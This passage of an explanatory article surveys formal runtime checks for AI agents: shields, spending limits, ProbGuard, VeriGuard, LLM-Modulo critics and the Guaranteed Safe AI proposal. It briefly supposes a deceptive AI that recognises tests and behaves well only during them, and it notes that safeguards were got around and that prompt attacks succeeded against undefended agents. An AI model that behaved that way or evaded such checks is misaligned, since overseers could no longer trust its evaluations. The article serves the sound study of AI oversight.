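Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so the shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because closing it for three seconds could drain 3 litres. The shield looks ahead, as MCTS does, but it covers every response in the model instead of sampling the promising ones.

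A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. The second method works with a policy that is already trained. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Neither proof depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

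If a faulty pipe delivers 3 litres per second, the guarantee no longer applies. The construction also counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent, so the shield allows every action from then on. A real tank would need a separate fallback, such as an overflow pipe.

### A spending limit and a rule against misleading people

Suppose a purchasing agent may spend at most $500. If it has spent s dollars and proposes a purchase at price p, the check allows the purchase when

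s + p ≤ 500

If the agent has already spent $430, the check allows a $60 purchase but blocks an $80 one. The agent can always stop buying, so if it is within the limit, it can stay there. The check doesn't require predicting what the agent will do next, and a persuasive web page can't change the sum.

Delayed charges make the problem more like the water tank. Suppose a hotel room costs $50 now and up to $30 in local tax on arrival. The booking brings the total to $480, which passes the check, but the tax could raise it to $510. The check therefore has to count the full $80 when the agent books. It also has to cover every payment method, because otherwise the agent could exceed the limit with a second card even if the arithmetic is correct.

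The rule "do not mislead the customer" has no such test. The agent might write that a ticket "can be changed free of charge" and leave out that the new flight usually costs more. The statement is true, but whether it misleads depends on what the customer already knows and will infer from it. A program can check that every price in a message matches the shop's records, but a misleading message can pass that check. A language model could judge the message instead, but it would be a learned verifier, so it would miss some misleading messages and flag some acceptable ones.

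### Estimating risk from recorded runs

A shield blocks any action that might lead to a violation, however unlikely. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; an earlier version was called Pro2Guard) instead estimates how likely a violation is and intervenes when the risk is too high. It bases its estimates on counts of what happened in recorded runs of the agent, whereas SafePred uses a language model's predictions.

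An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no properties, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. From the recordings, ProbGuard estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could possibly follow i. The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it was never recorded. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A standard program then computes the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.

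In one example, a household agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The chain gives an 86% chance of staying safe, below the required 90%, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt. ProbGuard can also be set to stop the agent. The researchers tested both responses on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini.

| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
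|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest stop setting, at least 87% of runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task. Warnings preserved most of the agent's usefulness but left about one run in seven unsafe.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving system, where it warned before every violation in seven scenarios. At a required chance of 30%, it raised no alarms on safe drives, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. At 70%, warnings came up to 39 seconds ahead, but every safe drive also triggered an alarm.

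The method is mathematically guaranteed, given enough recordings, to estimate the chance of staying safe to within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence. The researchers calculate that this takes 185 to 1,016 recordings for driving. For household tasks, they calculate that a stronger form of the guarantee takes 530 to about 100,000. They used 30 per scenario, so the guarantee does not cover the monitors they tested.

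The guarantee also assumes that the chosen properties capture everything that affects the agent's next state. If the agent behaves differently after an interruption and no property records interruptions, the estimate can be wrong no matter how many runs the chain is built from. Because the chain describes one agent's behavior, switching to a new language model would probably require new recordings.

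### Proving the code of a check

In *VeriGuard* (2025), Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues have a language model write a check as a Python function, and formal conditions the function must meet. For the spending limit, one condition would be that it never returns "allow" when s + p exceeds 500. The system first looks for ambiguities in the user's request, such as whether the $500 includes shipping, and asks the user or picks the most plausible reading. It then runs automatically generated tests. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets its conditions for every possible input, and returns any errors to the language model for repair.

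When the agent proposes an action, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. Suppose a subscription costs $49 a month and commits the customer for a year, or $588 in total. If the language model enters 49 as the price, the function behaves as proved and allows the purchase. The proof doesn't show that the model read the price correctly or that the formal conditions express what the user wanted. Miculicich and colleagues say users have to check those conditions themselves.

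On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the agent's language model. VeriGuard stopped every attack, and so did a simpler guard in which a language model judged each action directly, without code or proof. But agents completed more tasks under VeriGuard. With Claude Sonnet 4, they completed 85.1% of tasks under VeriGuard and 68.3% under the simpler guard, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro they completed 67.3% and 51.5%.

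Miculicich and colleagues also added VeriGuard's stages one at a time. The attack success rate had already reached 0% before they added formal verification, so the proof had no measurable effect on it, though a proof could still matter for rare inputs that a benchmark doesn't contain. When the system responded to violations only by warning the agent and asking for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded, but none did when it also blocked the offending tool call.

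### Language models with outside critics

Explicit rules can also check a whole plan before an agent carries it out. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which a language model proposes a plan and outside critics examine it. If a critic finds a fault, the language model receives the criticism and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Hard critics check correctness, while soft critics, which may themselves be language models, judge matters such as style.

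For tasks written in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, the hard critic is a program called VAL. It steps through the plan to check that each action is possible and that the plan reaches the goal. An accepted plan is therefore correct according to the formal description of the task, however unreliable the language model is, but the loop may never produce an acceptable plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked when it planned alone. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, success reached 82% in Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, and 70% in Logistics, a set of delivery problems. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with its names obscured, success reached only about 10%. Rejecting bad plans doesn't help much if the language model hardly ever proposes a good one.

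Travel plans are written in ordinary language, so in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), a language model first converts each plan into a structured form that the critics can read. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) applies the loop to trips through three to ten cities. Its critics check that the flights exist, that each stay has the right length, and that the traveller is in the right city for each event. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3.4% to 40%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 39.4% to 47%.

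### Current reasoning models on planning tasks

Newer results contradict the general claim by Kambhampati and colleagues that language models can't plan by themselves. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without any outside critic, although GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3%.

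*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. It compared language models with classical planners, programs that search systematically through the formal description. The table shows how many of 360 new tasks each solved, first with meaningful names and then with random strings in their place.

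| Solver | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Results varied widely by type of task, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the 45 problems about planetary rovers, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 and Gemini only 16. The planners run on a single processor core, often for only seconds, while the language models need far more computation.

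Wording still affects some models considerably. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld problems without changing the problems themselves. The tested language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never declined to answer, so the additional failures were all invalid plans.

An outside critic remains useful even for a strong planner, because a language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid. Corrêa and colleagues therefore checked every plan with the plan validator VAL.

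### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend such guarantees to powerful AI systems in general. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some AI systems will be at least as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear power plants, so their developers should have to provide quantitative evidence of safety.
2. Testing alone cannot provide strong enough evidence.
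3. A guarantee can come from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier working together.
4. Researchers can build these parts well enough, and the resulting systems can compete with systems that have no guarantee.

In support of the second premise, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Tests also rely on later inputs resembling the tested ones. Powerful AI may itself change the conditions in which it operates, and a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave well only during it.

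In the third premise, the world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that bears on safety and, where feasible, overestimate what could go wrong. The specification, ideally set after public deliberation, defines which effects are acceptable and how much risk society will tolerate. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. It may produce a full proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with more computation. A shield is a small example in which the tank model is the world model, the overflow rule is the specification, and the program that solves the game is the verifier.

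The fourth premise is the least certain. Dalrymple and colleagues say only that this research could plausibly succeed. A specification such as "never harm a person" needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Theoretical proposals for both exist, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalise in general.

### Bounding harm under an uncertain model

A designer may not know which world model is right. Yoshua Bengio, who co-authored the proposal, and his colleagues address this problem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They start with a set of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, and update these into posterior probabilities as data arrive.

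The true theory can look bad for a while through chance, but it seldom looks very bad. The probability that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm from any action is at all times no more than

max over theories i of (posteriorᵢ × harmᵢ) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

where harmᵢ is the chance of harm according to theory i. A similar argument gives a simpler test. Discard every theory whose posterior is below a threshold slightly smaller than δ × the true theory's prior, and assume the worst prediction among the rest.

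Suppose there are three theories, each with a prior of at least 10%, and δ is 5%, so the threshold is just under 0.5%:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.4% | 2% |
| C | 0.6% | 40% |

The posterior-weighted average prediction is about 0.5%. But theory C is still above the threshold, so the simpler test gives a limit of 40%. The formula gives 48%. If more data pushed C below the threshold, the simpler test's limit would fall to 2%. An agent that follows this rule avoids an action until it has almost ruled out every theory that predicts serious harm.

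The agent becomes more cautious as the number of theories grows. With a million theories that start out equally likely, a theory's posterior has to fall below about 1 in 20 million before the agent can ignore the harm it predicts. The result also assumes that the true theory is in the set. If every theory leaves out the same danger, the calculated limit can be low despite a high danger.

### How far a guarantee reaches

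The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof can't ensure safety if its model or specification is wrong. In the examples of the faulty pipe and the misread subscription price, the proof is valid but the harm still happens. The objection is stronger for a general-purpose agent, which can affect the world in ways nobody thought to model.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety argument, including one based on testing, rests on assumptions, and that people can audit the certificate a verifier produces. Their approach also allows a verifier to use several models and specifications, or probabilities over them, instead of requiring one perfect model. The models can be designed to overestimate the dangers to leave a margin for error.

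This reply is convincing for systems with few ways to affect the world. With a cautious model of the water tank, only the top few litres of capacity go unused. For an agent that writes emails, however, a model that included every possible reaction by the reader would rule out every email. Including fewer reactions would make the agent useful again, but the guarantee would then depend on a guess about how readers will react.

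Progress in 2025 and 2026 has mainly made formal models and proofs easier to produce. Language models can write the rules of many games as programs, and AlphaProof can find difficult mathematical proofs. La Malfa and colleagues had language models translate planning problems into PDDL, which a classical planner then solved. This raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 33.3% to 100% on Mystery Blocksworld and from 7.3% to 100% on an obscured version of Logistics.

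On trip planning, however, GPT-5.4 scored 3.3% with the planner and 5.3% without it, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about 98% either way. A language model graded these answers, a method that La Malfa and colleagues consider fragile. The planner helped GPT-5.4 most on puzzles with a small, fixed set of actions. Even the trip problems supplied all the relevant facts, such as which cities have direct flights, whereas an agent that books real flights would have to find those facts itself and notice when they change.
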